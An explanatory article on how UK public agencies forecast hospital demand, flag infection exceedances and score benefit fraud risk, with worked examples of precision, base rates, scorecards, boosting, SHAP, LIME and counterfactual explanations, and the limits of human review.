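# Explainable prediction of service demand, outbreaks and fraud in government, with people making the decisions

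## What agencies predict and where a person decides

Public agencies use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many emergency patients a hospital will admit next Tuesday, whether an infection is spreading faster than usual for the time of year, or whether a benefit claim is mistaken or fraudulent. Some of the models are decades old and do little more than compare this week's count with earlier years. Others use machine learning, in which developers fit a program to many past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. Both kinds produce a number that someone has to act on. Agencies tend to promise the public that they can explain how the model arrived at that number and that a person makes the decision.

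### Three predictions

Hospitals have to set rotas and find beds before patients arrive. NHS England's *Accident and Emergency (A&E) Forecasting Tool* forecasts emergency admissions up to three weeks ahead for a single site, a hospital trust, a region or the whole country. Each forecast comes with prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true number with a stated probability. A manager can choose a 95% interval, which is wide but very likely to contain the true number, or a narrower 50% interval, which should miss it about half the time. *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*, a UK government press release from December 2025, lists past admissions, temperature forecasts and the day of the week among the inputs. It also reports 170 active users a month across 50 organisations, an average of three to four people in each.

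The second task is noticing that an infection is on the rise. Laboratories in England send their positive test results to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Once a week, an algorithm compares the number of reports of each infection with a baseline from past data and calculates an upper limit for that week. A count above the limit is called an "exceedance", and it prompts someone to look. The agency's first version of this method, the Farrington algorithm, dates from the early 1990s (Simms, 2025). An exceedance does not necessarily mean there is an outbreak. UKHSA's *Operational guidance for investigating and managing STI outbreaks* notes that the laboratory system holds only positive results and is probably incomplete for many sexually transmitted infections. Gonorrhoea reports may therefore jump because more people have the infection or because a clinic has started testing more people,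 and the count alone does not show which.

The third example concerns individual claimants. Someone who claims Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance while waiting for the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, describes how a machine-learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and how the riskiest requests go to an employee before DWP pays any money.

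### Totals and individuals

The hospital model produces a forecast, which is a prediction of a quantity for a place and a period. The advances model produces a risk score, a number that officials use to rank one case against others. One agency may do both. The Department for Work and Pensions also has a model that forecasts spending on each benefit in Northern Ireland from past expenditure, caseloads and population projections. If that forecast is wrong by a few million pounds, somebody has to revise a budget, but no claimant receives less money as a result.

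Forecast errors can still hurt people. A hospital that expects 40 admissions and gets 60 will have patients waiting on trolleys. But the harm is spread across whoever comes in that day, and the hospital doesn't have to look for the error, because by the next morning it knows how many people it admitted. NHS England's *Accident and emergency admissions forecasting tool FDP product privacy notice* mentions a feature that lets users compare recent forecasts with the admissions that followed.

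An error in a risk score, by contrast, falls on a named person, who may have done nothing wrong and who asked for the advance because the rent was due. The error also tends to stay hidden. The department learns that a suspicious-looking request was honest only if an employee looks into it properly, and that an innocent-looking one was fraudulent only if somebody checks requests that raised no suspicion.

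Outbreak alarms resemble both demand forecasts and fraud predictions. The underlying prediction is a count for a place, as in a demand forecast, but the upper limit turns it into a yes or no. The agency can therefore make the same two errors as when it checks a claim for fraud. It can send an epidemiologist to investigate when there is no outbreak, or it can miss the start of one.

### How a score goes wrong

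Developers build a risk score from training data, meaning past cases whose outcomes the agency believes it knows. Each case has features, which are recorded facts such as the claimant's age or the type of claim. The developers fit the model so that cases resembling past frauds receive high scores and the rest receive low ones. Then someone picks a threshold, and every new case that scores above it becomes a flag, a case marked for human attention. For the advances model, the department discloses that the features are claim characteristics and that the outcomes come from earlier advances. It withholds the rest, saying that fraudsters could use it.

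The agency's records of past outcomes may be wrong or incomplete. If the officials who handled past claims checked some kinds of claimant more closely than others, the training data will contain more known fraud among those claimants, and the model will reproduce that pattern.

Any threshold can produce false positives, which are flagged cases that have no problem, and false negatives, which are cases that have the problem but aren't flagged. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claims are wrong, a base rate of 3%, and the model flags 60% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

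| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Correct claims | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

The share of flags that are right, called precision, is 180 out of 665, or 27%. Nearly three in four of the people flagged have submitted a correct claim. Although only 5% of correct claims are flagged, they make up most of the flags because there are 9,700 correct claims and only 300 wrong ones.

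Accuracy alone does not show any of this. The model in the table classifies 9,395 claims correctly, or 94%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 97%. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a filter that labels every email as spam. If 90% of incoming email is spam, the filter is 90% accurate but useless.

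In general, with base rate *b*, a share *c* of wrong cases caught and a share *f* of correct cases flagged:

precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Actual base rates vary widely between benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates from a checked sample that, excluding advances, the department overpaid 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims, 3 in 100 claims for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) and 2 in 100 State Pension claims. With *c* and *f* as before, precision rises to 76% at a base rate of 21% and drops to 20% at a base rate of 2%, even though the model is equally good in both cases. An agency that moves a well-performing model from one benefit to another can therefore get mostly false flags even if no one makes a technical mistake.

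Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If a stricter setting catches 40% of the wrong claims and flags 2% of the correct ones, it flags 120 wrong claims and 194 correct ones, a precision of 38%. The agency then pays 180 wrong claims instead of 120. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a delayed payment to an honest claimant matters compared with an overpayment to a dishonest one, which cannot be determined statistically.

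The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the advances model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. (The model in the table would score 9, since 27% is nine times 3%.) This ratio doesn't show how many flagged people were honest, because that also depends on how common fraud is. If 3% of requests were fraudulent, about 91% of flags would be wrong; if 20% were, about 42% would be.

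The department counts a flag as correct when the employee who reviews it refuses the advance. This may be the only measure readily available, but it assumes the reviewer is right. If an employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant whom the model flagged, the refusal counts as a correct flag and makes the model look more accurate.

### Four places for a person

"A human makes the decision" can refer to at least four different moments.

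People make the earliest decision before there are any cases, when they choose what the model should predict and where to set the threshold. The choice of target isn't obvious, and official descriptions of the hospital tool differ on it. The government press release describes the tool as predicting attendance at emergency departments, while NHS England describes it as predicting admissions. Many people who attend go home the same day, so a manager looking for beds needs a forecast of admissions, while one staffing the waiting room needs a forecast of attendance.

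The choice of what to predict matters more with benefits, because a payment can be wrong in several ways. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the department's estimates of overpayments in 2025–26 as £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimants' honest errors and £1.1 billion from officials' errors. Fraud is distinguished from honest error by evidence or suspicion of intent. The line between claimants' and officials' errors is also disputed, and the auditor has objected since 2018–19 that the department blames some claimants for misreporting income from other benefits when its own records show that income. Officials' errors also led to underpayments of £1.2 billion, and claimants went without a further £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes. Whoever sets fraud as a model's target decides, for every claimant at once, that the model will not be used to find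 this unpaid money.

Next, someone may read the output. The hospital manager considers the forecast together with information the model lacks, such as the closure of a nearby walk-in centre on Friday. NHS England intends the tool to be used alongside such local information. A public health specialist checks whether the cases behind an exceedance have anything in common. In the advances system, nobody reads the output for individual requests. The employee who receives a referral sees no score and is not told that the model produced the referral, and the department mixes in control cases so that a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt.

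The employee at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides each case on the evidence, without seeing the score, whereas an official who has the score on screen and four minutes per file may do little except read it. It also matters which cases reach a person. The DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions, yet the same entry compares flagged requests with those "approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if automatic approval does not count as a decision. In the table's example, an official sees the 665 flagged claims but not the 120 wrong claims among the other 9,335, apart from any that turn up in a control sample, which is a set of cases an agency sends for review regardless of their score. The DWP does take such a sample, partly to watch for false negatives.

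The last place is the appeal. The department says that claimants can appeal in the usual way and that a refusal does not stop them from asking for another advance. Appeals can correct few of the model's errors, though. An appeal can correct a false positive that the reviewer also got wrong, if the claimant has the time and confidence to pursue it. If the model flagged a claimant and an employee then approved the advance, the payment was delayed (the median delay was one day), but there is no refusal to appeal against, and nobody appeals when a fraud goes unnoticed. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argues that people should know when an automated tool has played a part in a decision about them, since otherwise they can hardly use their rights.

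### Why agencies promise both

One reason to have a person decide is that many flagged claims are correct. In the example, an agency that refused every flagged claim would turn away 485 people with correct claims to stop 180 wrong ones. No minister would want to defend that, so someone has to sort the correct claims from the wrong ones. Another reason is that officials can be made to answer for the result. A claimant can ask an official for reasons, and a court or a parliamentary committee can ask the official's superiors. The DWP calls human intervention the "ultimate safeguard", and its spokesperson told Trendall that "Real people always make the final call".

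Explanation is meant to make such answers possible. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* defines explainability as the ability to describe how a system arrives at a given output or decision, and treats this openness as the basis for scrutiny, accountability and trust. Besides these benefits to the public, agencies and developers often hope that an official who can see why the model flagged a claim will be better able to notice when the reason is a bad one.

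Both promises assume that the reviewer will catch the model's mistakes. A perfect reviewer of the 665 flagged claims would stop the 180 wrong ones, and the 485 honest claimants would wait a little longer. If the reviewer instead accepted every flag, all 665 people would lose their money, and the agency would record a precision of 100% because it scores the model by the reviewer's refusals. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance, or automation bias among psychologists. An explanation might reduce it by pointing the reviewer to a fact worth checking, but it might equally make a wrong flag more convincing.

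The model's error rates cannot show which of these happens. *Conditions of benefits and risks when algorithmic technology is implemented* (2026), a review of 157 works on policing and fraud detection, treats decisions as the joint result of the technical system's quality, the way people work with it and the institution around it. For the claims in the table, it is not known how many of the 485 false flags a real official would clear, with or without an explanation on the screen, or whether anyone would find the 120.

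## What it means to explain a prediction

An agency can explain its model's outputs in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its workings directly. Or it can use a model of any complexity and then run a separate method that produces an account of each output, called a post-hoc explanation. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice for algorithms that assign unemployed people to training programmes, and uses small decision trees that an official can follow from top to bottom.

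Researchers use "interpretable" in different ways. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reserves the word for models deliberately restricted in form so that people can use or check them. In *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, Liu and Yu (2026) use it for techniques that describe a complex model after the fact. An agency that calls its model interpretable could mean either, so it helps to ask which.

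### Scorecards

The oldest readable model is the points scorecard. About a century ago the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points for their background and criminal history, and read off their chances of succeeding on parole. Doctors still use scorecards of this kind. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, print a complete one, which estimates whether a breast lesion is malignant in patients who have had a biopsy:

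| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply bounded) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 |

A second table converts the total into a risk: 10.6% for −5 points, 22.8% for −2, 35.2% for 0, 50% for 2 and 71.4% for 5 or more. A 62-year-old whose lesion has a sharp margin and neither of the listed shapes gets −5 + 3 = −2 points, which means a risk of 22.8%. At 55 she would have had −5 points and a risk of 10.6%. Anyone who finds a wrong age in the file can redo the sum on paper.

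Making a good scorecard is harder than using one. The traditional method is to fit a statistical model and round its coefficients to whole numbers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. This removes half the features and gives the most important one the same weight as each of the next two. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) warns that rounding can also spoil calibration, so that cases scored at 20% no longer turn out positive about 20% of the time. FasterRisk instead searches for small sets of features that predict well, tries many ways of scaling their coefficients before rounding, and keeps the whole-number versions that lose the least accuracy.

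The search produces a pool of scorecards that are about equally good. Another scorecard from the same data drops the oval shape and adds a point for being 45 or over. Given one malignant and one benign lesion at random, the scorecard in the table ranks the malignant one higher 85.3% of the time, and the alternative does so 85.9% of the time. But for a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion and neither kind of margin, the scorecard in the table puts the risk at 22.8% because of the shape, and the alternative puts it at 34.6% because of her age. Both scorecards are completely transparent. Reading a model shows how it arrived at a number, but the same data may support another model that arrives at a different number for different reasons.

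### Additive models and boosting

A scorecard cuts each feature into a few steps. A generalized additive model, a type that the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, gives each feature a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, for example the probability that a claim is wrong, and β₀ is a starting value. For each feature i, the curve fᵢ converts the recorded value xᵢ into an amount to add. The link function g sets the scale on which the amounts are added. For probabilities, that scale is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, so the sum never implies a probability above 100%.

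Suppose a model scores benefit claims on two facts, whether the claimant has a new bank account and whether they have recently moved. It puts the risk of a wrong claim at 4% for neither, 10% for a new account alone, 6% for a recent move alone and 20% for both. On the log-odds scale, a new account adds 0.98 and a recent move adds 0.43. An additive model that matched the 4%, 10% and 6% would give only 14.5% for a claim with both, because it can only add the two amounts. To reach 20%, it would have to add another 0.38 for the combination.

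The explainable boosting machine, the type of model Amsterdam chose to screen welfare applications, can learn such extra amounts. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), a paper on Microsoft's free software for the method, describes how it learns. The program starts with the same prediction for every case. It fits a very small decision tree, with a few yes-or-no splits on one feature, to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to its prediction. It does the same with each of the other features in turn, then starts again with the first. For the best results, the developers recommend adding 1% of each correction and making 5,000 passes through the features. Because the steps are so small, the order of the features doesn't matter. The program also repeats the process on random resamples of the data and averages the results.

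At the end, the program adds up all the trees that used a given feature, such as the claimant's age, and the total is the curve for that feature. To score a new claim, the computer looks up one value per curve and adds them. The program also picks out the pairs of features that interact most and learns a term for each pair. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) points out that people can still inspect these terms, because a curve for one feature fits on a graph and a term for two fits on a heat map. Terms for three features are also possible, but according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), the charts of the overall model leave them out.

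Nori and colleagues compared their boosting machine with other methods on five data sets. On 284,807 records of possible credit fraud, it ranked a random fraudulent record above a random honest one 97.5% of the time. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees and is hard to read, scored 98.1%, and plain logistic regression scored 97.9%. On data about customers leaving a telecoms company, the boosting machine and XGBoost both scored 85% and logistic regression 80%. Every method ran on its default settings. LightGBM, another tree method, scored only 68.5% on the fraud data, probably more because those settings were unsuitable than because the method is weak. The developers ran these tests themselves, but other researchers have since reported similar results. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests from 2023 in which the boosting machine performed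 about as well as XGBoost.

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that an accurate and transparent model can still contain effects that specialists cannot justify. It proposes training the full model and then having experts remove or add terms, even if this makes the model less accurate. Overlapping features also cause problems. If an agency records both the age of a bank account and the date of the first payment into it, the rotation will tend to split one effect between two curves, and each curve will make the effect look weaker than it is.

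### Shapley values

An agency that already has a model nobody can read needs a post-hoc method. The most common one in government and business is probably SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It builds on a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members according to what each contributes. SHAP treats the features as the members and the prediction as the proceeds.

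In the example, a claim with a new account and a new address has a risk of 20%, which is 16 percentage points above the 4% baseline. How much of the rise belongs to each fact depends on which one the calculation adds first. SHAP averages over all the orders:

| Order | New account adds | New address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Account, then address | 6 (4% to 10%) | 10 (10% to 20%) |
| Address, then account | 14 (6% to 20%) | 2 (4% to 6%) |
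| Average | 10 | 6 |

The account receives 10 points and the address 6, which sum to 16. For n features, with v(S) standing for the prediction when the model has only the features in the set S, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is ½. With 30 features there are over a billion sets, so programs estimate the answer from a sample of them or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

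Lundberg and Lee show that only this formula has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature has a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. This result is one reason the method is so popular.

The output is easy to misread. Without the new address, the same claim would have a risk of 10%, not the 14% a caseworker might infer from "new address: 6 points". The two facts together add 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 8 points equally between them, so neither number shows how the risk would change if one fact were different.

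### LIME and counterfactuals

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a complex model's prediction for a single case by fitting a simple model around that case. LIME makes thousands of copies of the case, each with some features switched off, and runs the complex model to score each copy. It then fits a short linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

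The result depends on how quickly the weight falls off with distance, as the two-fact example shows. If all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting formula is 2% plus 10 points for the account and 6 for the address. It gives 18% for a claim that the model scores at 20%. If nearly all the weight goes to the claim itself and the two combinations that differ from it by one fact, the contributions become 14 points for the account and 10 for the address. That formula fits those three combinations exactly but gives minus 4% for a claim with neither fact, since it is only meant to hold close to the original claim.

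Researchers call an explanation faithful if it corresponds to what the model computed. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula when the model behaves irregularly even close to the case, and suggest showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits. The explanation also depends partly on chance, because the copies are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

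*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change in the data that would alter the model's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. If the agency flags every claim with a risk above 15%, the claimant in the example could learn that the agency would not have flagged the claim without the new address.

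The same is true of the new account. Someone has to choose which of the two the claimant hears about, and a claimant who hears only about the address won't think to check whether the record of the account is right. Counterfactuals can also be useless as advice. Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast paying off debt, which a person can do, with becoming ten years younger, which is impossible. Many agencies have only enough staff for a fixed number of cases, say the 200 with the highest scores. Whether someone is on that list depends on everyone else's scores, so a change that would have taken them off it last month may not be enough this month. In fraud work, a dishonest claimant can use the advice to avoid being flagged.

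Agencies may also want to have a large language model write the explanation in ordinary sentences. If it only rewords a list of contributions, staff can check the text against the list. If it has no access to the calculation, it can give a plausible reason for a claim's 20% score that had nothing to do with how the score was calculated. One test is to change the fact named in the explanation, rerun the prediction model and see whether the score changes.

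### Different explanations of the same score

SHAP gave the new account 10 points and the new address 6 because it compared the claim with one that had neither. An official might reasonably want to compare it with claims from other people who have just opened an account. The baseline is then 10%, the new account contributes nothing, and the new address contributes all of the remaining 10 points. The main reason for the score is now the new address instead of the new account, although the claim and the model haven't changed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that none is free of assumptions. They want anyone who publishes contributions to state the baseline and the other choices behind them.

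Overlapping features make this worse. SHAP relies on an estimate of what the model would predict without a feature, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that both usual ways of estimating this have drawbacks.

One way to leave a feature out is to replace its value with values from other cases, ignoring how features are related. If a model uses both monthly and annual rent, the method may keep a claimant's £500 a month and insert someone else's £14,000 a year. The model's training data contained no such claim, so its output may be meaningless, yet the explanation uses it. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that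 the explanations made the models look fair.

The alternative is to preserve the relationships between features. This takes extra modelling, and it makes the answer depend on how many columns the database has. Suppose the agency stores the change of address twice, in two columns that always agree. The second column adds no information, and the model's predictions stay the same. Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas for a duplicated feature, however, the account's share rises from 10 points to 11.3, and each address column gets 2.3, or 4.7 together instead of 6. If one of the columns held a protected characteristic and the other a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures.

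*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models in which a feature irrelevant to the prediction gets a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. The paper calculates these values exactly, so better estimation would not fix the problem. It proves that such models exist but does not show how often an agency would encounter one.

Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen this. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal for which one method counted a past bankruptcy towards refusal and another counted it towards approval.

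The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on several data sets. One set had only seven features and covered 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, had rated as high or low risk. For a neural network trained on these data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of loan applications with 20 features. They disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about logistic regression, so explanations may be least consistent for the models that are hardest to understand without them.

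Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the claims example, contributions of 10 and 6, 14 and 10, or 0 and 10 are all correct answers to slightly different questions. But users tend to take them all as answers to "why did this claim score 20%?" When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know. An agency that shows officials one explanation has chosen for them, and they will probably never see the others.

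### Contributions and causes

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. Sarpong and Commey point out that most of these methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and data rarely satisfy.

The difference matters when officials use an explanation to decide what to do. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of American police departments that use models to predict which officers are at risk of an incident such as using unjustified force. If the explanation for one officer points to a run of high-stress calls, the department might move the officer to calmer duties. The researchers caution that such explanations are not truly causal. Moving the officer will help if stressful calls lead to incidents, but will do little if supervisors send their most aggressive officers to the most difficult calls.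 The model would make the same prediction in either case. Liu and Yu suggest treating patterns in a predictive model as hypotheses and testing them separately with methods designed to find causes. A department could do this by changing the duties of some officers but not others and comparing the results.

### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin thinks agencies should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her main argument is that a simple explanation cannot be faithful to a complex model in every case, since otherwise the agency could use the explanation instead of the model. If the two agree in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

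Agreement isn't enough either, because an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that the tool was biased. In Rudin's view the approximation could not show that COMPAS used race, because age and criminal record, which it does use, are correlated with race. (The tool might still treat racial groups unequally, but that takes a different kind of evidence.)

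The argument that an explanation agrees only imperfectly with the model fits LIME better than SHAP, whose contributions add up to the model's output, apart from estimation error, once the baseline is included. SHAP's weak point is the choice of baseline, because it changes the contributions. Two features might contribute 10 and 6 under one baseline and 0 and 10 under another, and both pairs would add up correctly with their own baselines.

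Rudin also argues that complex models lead to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information for each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. A judge who cannot see how the model works also has trouble combining its prediction with other facts. For example, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, and some judges may not know that.

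Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on tables of meaningful features. One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, using only age and number of past crimes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to interpret the results, which exposed faults in the data that they could then correct.

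Amarasinghe and colleagues, who had worked on more than a hundred public policy projects, are less sure that this carries over. Interpretable models often depend on carefully prepared features, and government data rarely come that way. One project they describe combined jail bookings, ambulance calls and mental health records, and each source can yield counts for the past six months, the past year and the past five years. Reducing all of this to a dozen meaningful features takes a lot of work and may discard useful information. Even a linear model is impossible to understand when hundreds of features matter, as Ribeiro and colleagues note. For photographs and free text, complex models can be much more accurate. Rudin accepts this for images, but believes that some interpretability is possible even there without losing accuracy.

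The best way to choose between a readable and an opaque model for a particular service is to build both and compare them on later cases. Bearth and colleagues made a similar comparison using Swiss records of unemployed people and training programmes. They estimated that requiring readable and fair rules would reduce average employment chances only slightly. The estimate comes from past data on one country's programmes, and they stress that readable rules aren't automatically fair. Still, most benefit claims reach the agency as tables of dates, amounts and categories, and readable models do well on this kind of data. An agency that wants to use an opaque model on these claims should have to show how much more accurate it is than a readable one.

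### Who needs which explanation

A developer needs to find mistakes before the model goes live. Explanations are good at exposing leakage, where the training data contain information that won't be available when the model makes predictions. In the police example, the records might include the outcome of each investigation, which is known only long after the incident. An explanation showing that this feature dominates the predictions would reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a program that sorted messages from two online discussion groups, on Christianity and atheism. It was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers, which have nothing to do with either subject.

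A manager deciding whether to adopt a model needs to know what drives its scores in general, in terms that people in the service use. Amarasinghe and colleagues compare "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years", which a senior police officer can judge, with "positive first principal component of arrest data", which means nothing to someone without statistical training.

A caseworker has to decide whether to act on a particular score. Even a useful model can be wrong about most of the cases it flags, and a list of what contributed to the score might help the caseworker guess which of those cases it got wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that this list won't be enough, and that caseworkers also need to know how unusual the case is and how the model performed on similar ones.

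The person affected needs to know which facts the agency used, so they can correct any that are wrong, and what could change the outcome. They rarely get an explanation they can use. Tessa Cramwinckel, a student who worked with the Dutch statistics office, says in *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* that "explainability" usually means scientists can explain an algorithm to one another but not to ordinary citizens.

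An auditor has to examine the whole model and has reason to distrust the agency's explanations, since a developer can build a model whose explanations hide what it does. Access to the model and to real cases is more useful than those explanations, because the auditor can then change one feature at a time, compare error rates between groups and check whether a supposedly neutral feature stands in for a protected one.

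In 2020 Amarasinghe and colleagues looked for studies that tested explanations on a real policy problem, with real data and the intended users. They found none that met all three conditions.

### A reason for the score is not evidence about the case

Suppose a caseworker opens the claim from the example and reads: "Risk 20%. Main reasons: new bank account, new address." If the model is well calibrated, four out of five claims like this one are correct. The two reasons don't change that, because the 20% already includes their effect.

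Yet it is natural to read the two facts as confirmation of the prediction. They have already raised the risk that the claim is wrong from 4% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by six, from 1:24 to 1:4. A caseworker who starts from 20% and counts the same facts again multiplies the odds by another six and ends up at 60%. The claim now looks more likely to be wrong than right, although the caseworker has learned nothing new about it.

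Evidence about the case has to come from outside the score. Suppose the caseworker asks the claimant for a tenancy agreement, which 60% of people with wrong claims and 5% of people with correct claims fail to produce. A missing agreement then multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the risk from 20% to 75%. If the claimant produces one, the risk falls to about 10%.

An explanation can help by showing the caseworker which records to check. For example, the "new" account may be an old one that the bank renumbered after a merger. In that case the model's input was wrong, and once the caseworker corrects it, the predicted risk drops from 20% to 6%.

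## Forecasting demand for public services

Unlike a caseworker, who can ask the claimant for a document to check a doubtful risk score, a hospital manager who doubts next Tuesday's forecast can only look at how the model arrived at the number and how close its earlier forecasts came to the real counts.

### From past counts to a forecast

Demand models usually start with several years of daily counts and split them into parts that either repeat or change slowly:

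demand = trend + day of the week + time of year + holidays + weather + chance

A model of this kind, fitted to one hospital's past admissions, might forecast 120 admissions for the Tuesday after Easter:

| Part | Admissions |
|---|---|
| Current level, including the trend | 110 |
| Tuesday | +3 |
| Time of year | −2 |
| First day after a bank holiday | +8 |
| Colder than usual | +1 |
| Forecast | 120 |

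The program chooses the amounts that best fit the past counts. The weekday amounts are easy to estimate, because five years of data contain about 260 of each weekday. But the data contain only five Tuesdays after Easter, so if admissions on those days averaged 14 above normal, much of that difference may be due to chance.

A hierarchical model deals with this by fitting many hospitals together and pulling each hospital's estimate towards the average for all of them. Suppose the holiday adds 6 admissions on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4 across hospitals, and single days at this hospital vary with a standard deviation of 15. The hospital's own figure of 14 then gets a weight of 4² / (4² + 15²/5), or about a quarter, and the estimate is about 8.

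Developers can also give the same information to boosted trees. Each past day becomes a row in a table, with columns for the weekday, the temperature and the latest known count for the same weekday. The trees can automatically account for demand on cold Mondays being higher than the separate effects of cold and Monday combined. But trees predict by averaging past days that looked similar, so they rarely forecast much above the highest count in their training data. If demand is growing, the developers have to model the trend separately. They also need a post-hoc method such as SHAP to explain the forecast, whereas a manager can read the parts of an additive model directly.

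Both kinds of model have less information about distant days. For a day three weeks away, the latest count is three weeks old, and the best available temperature estimate is close to the average for the date.

The forecast of 120 is the middle of a range. To get the range, the program can draw thousands of sets of amounts that fit the past reasonably well and simulate the day's admissions under each set. The middle half of the simulated results is the 50% prediction interval.

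Part of the forecast range would remain even if the model were perfect. When people fall ill independently of one another, the standard deviation of a day's count is about the square root of its average. A hospital that averages 120 admissions a day would have a standard deviation of 11, or 9% of the average. For a group that averages 5 admissions a day, such as small children at one hospital, chance alone produces anything from 1 to 10 on 95% of days. Chance hardly matters for the whole country. NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* (2026) reports 2.44 million visits to accident and emergency (A&E) departments in September, or about 81,000 a day, and the standard deviation due to chance would be only 0.4% of that daily figure.

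### Testing on later dates

Developers test a demand model on the most recent data, which they leave out when fitting it. They might fit the model to counts up to the end of 2024, forecast the first three weeks of 2025, compare the forecast with the actual counts, then move the cut-off forward a week and repeat. Leaving out randomly chosen days instead would make the test too easy, because a model fitted to Monday's and Wednesday's counts in a flu wave can estimate Tuesday's without being able to forecast future demand.

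Tests also have to use the other inputs as they were on the day of the forecast. A developer who tests with the recorded temperature, when the model would have had only a weather forecast, will overstate the model's accuracy.

The errors mean little without a comparison, usually with a naive forecast that repeats the count from the same day last week. For the second and third weeks ahead, the naive forecast repeats the latest known week. A complicated model that can't beat it isn't worth maintaining. Suppose a model forecasts 120, 117 and 108 admissions and the hospital gets 128, 112 and 109. The errors are 8, 5 and 1, an average of 4.7. If last week's counts were 116, 120 and 112, the naive forecast has errors of 12, 8 and 3, an average of 7.7. The model's average error is 39% lower.

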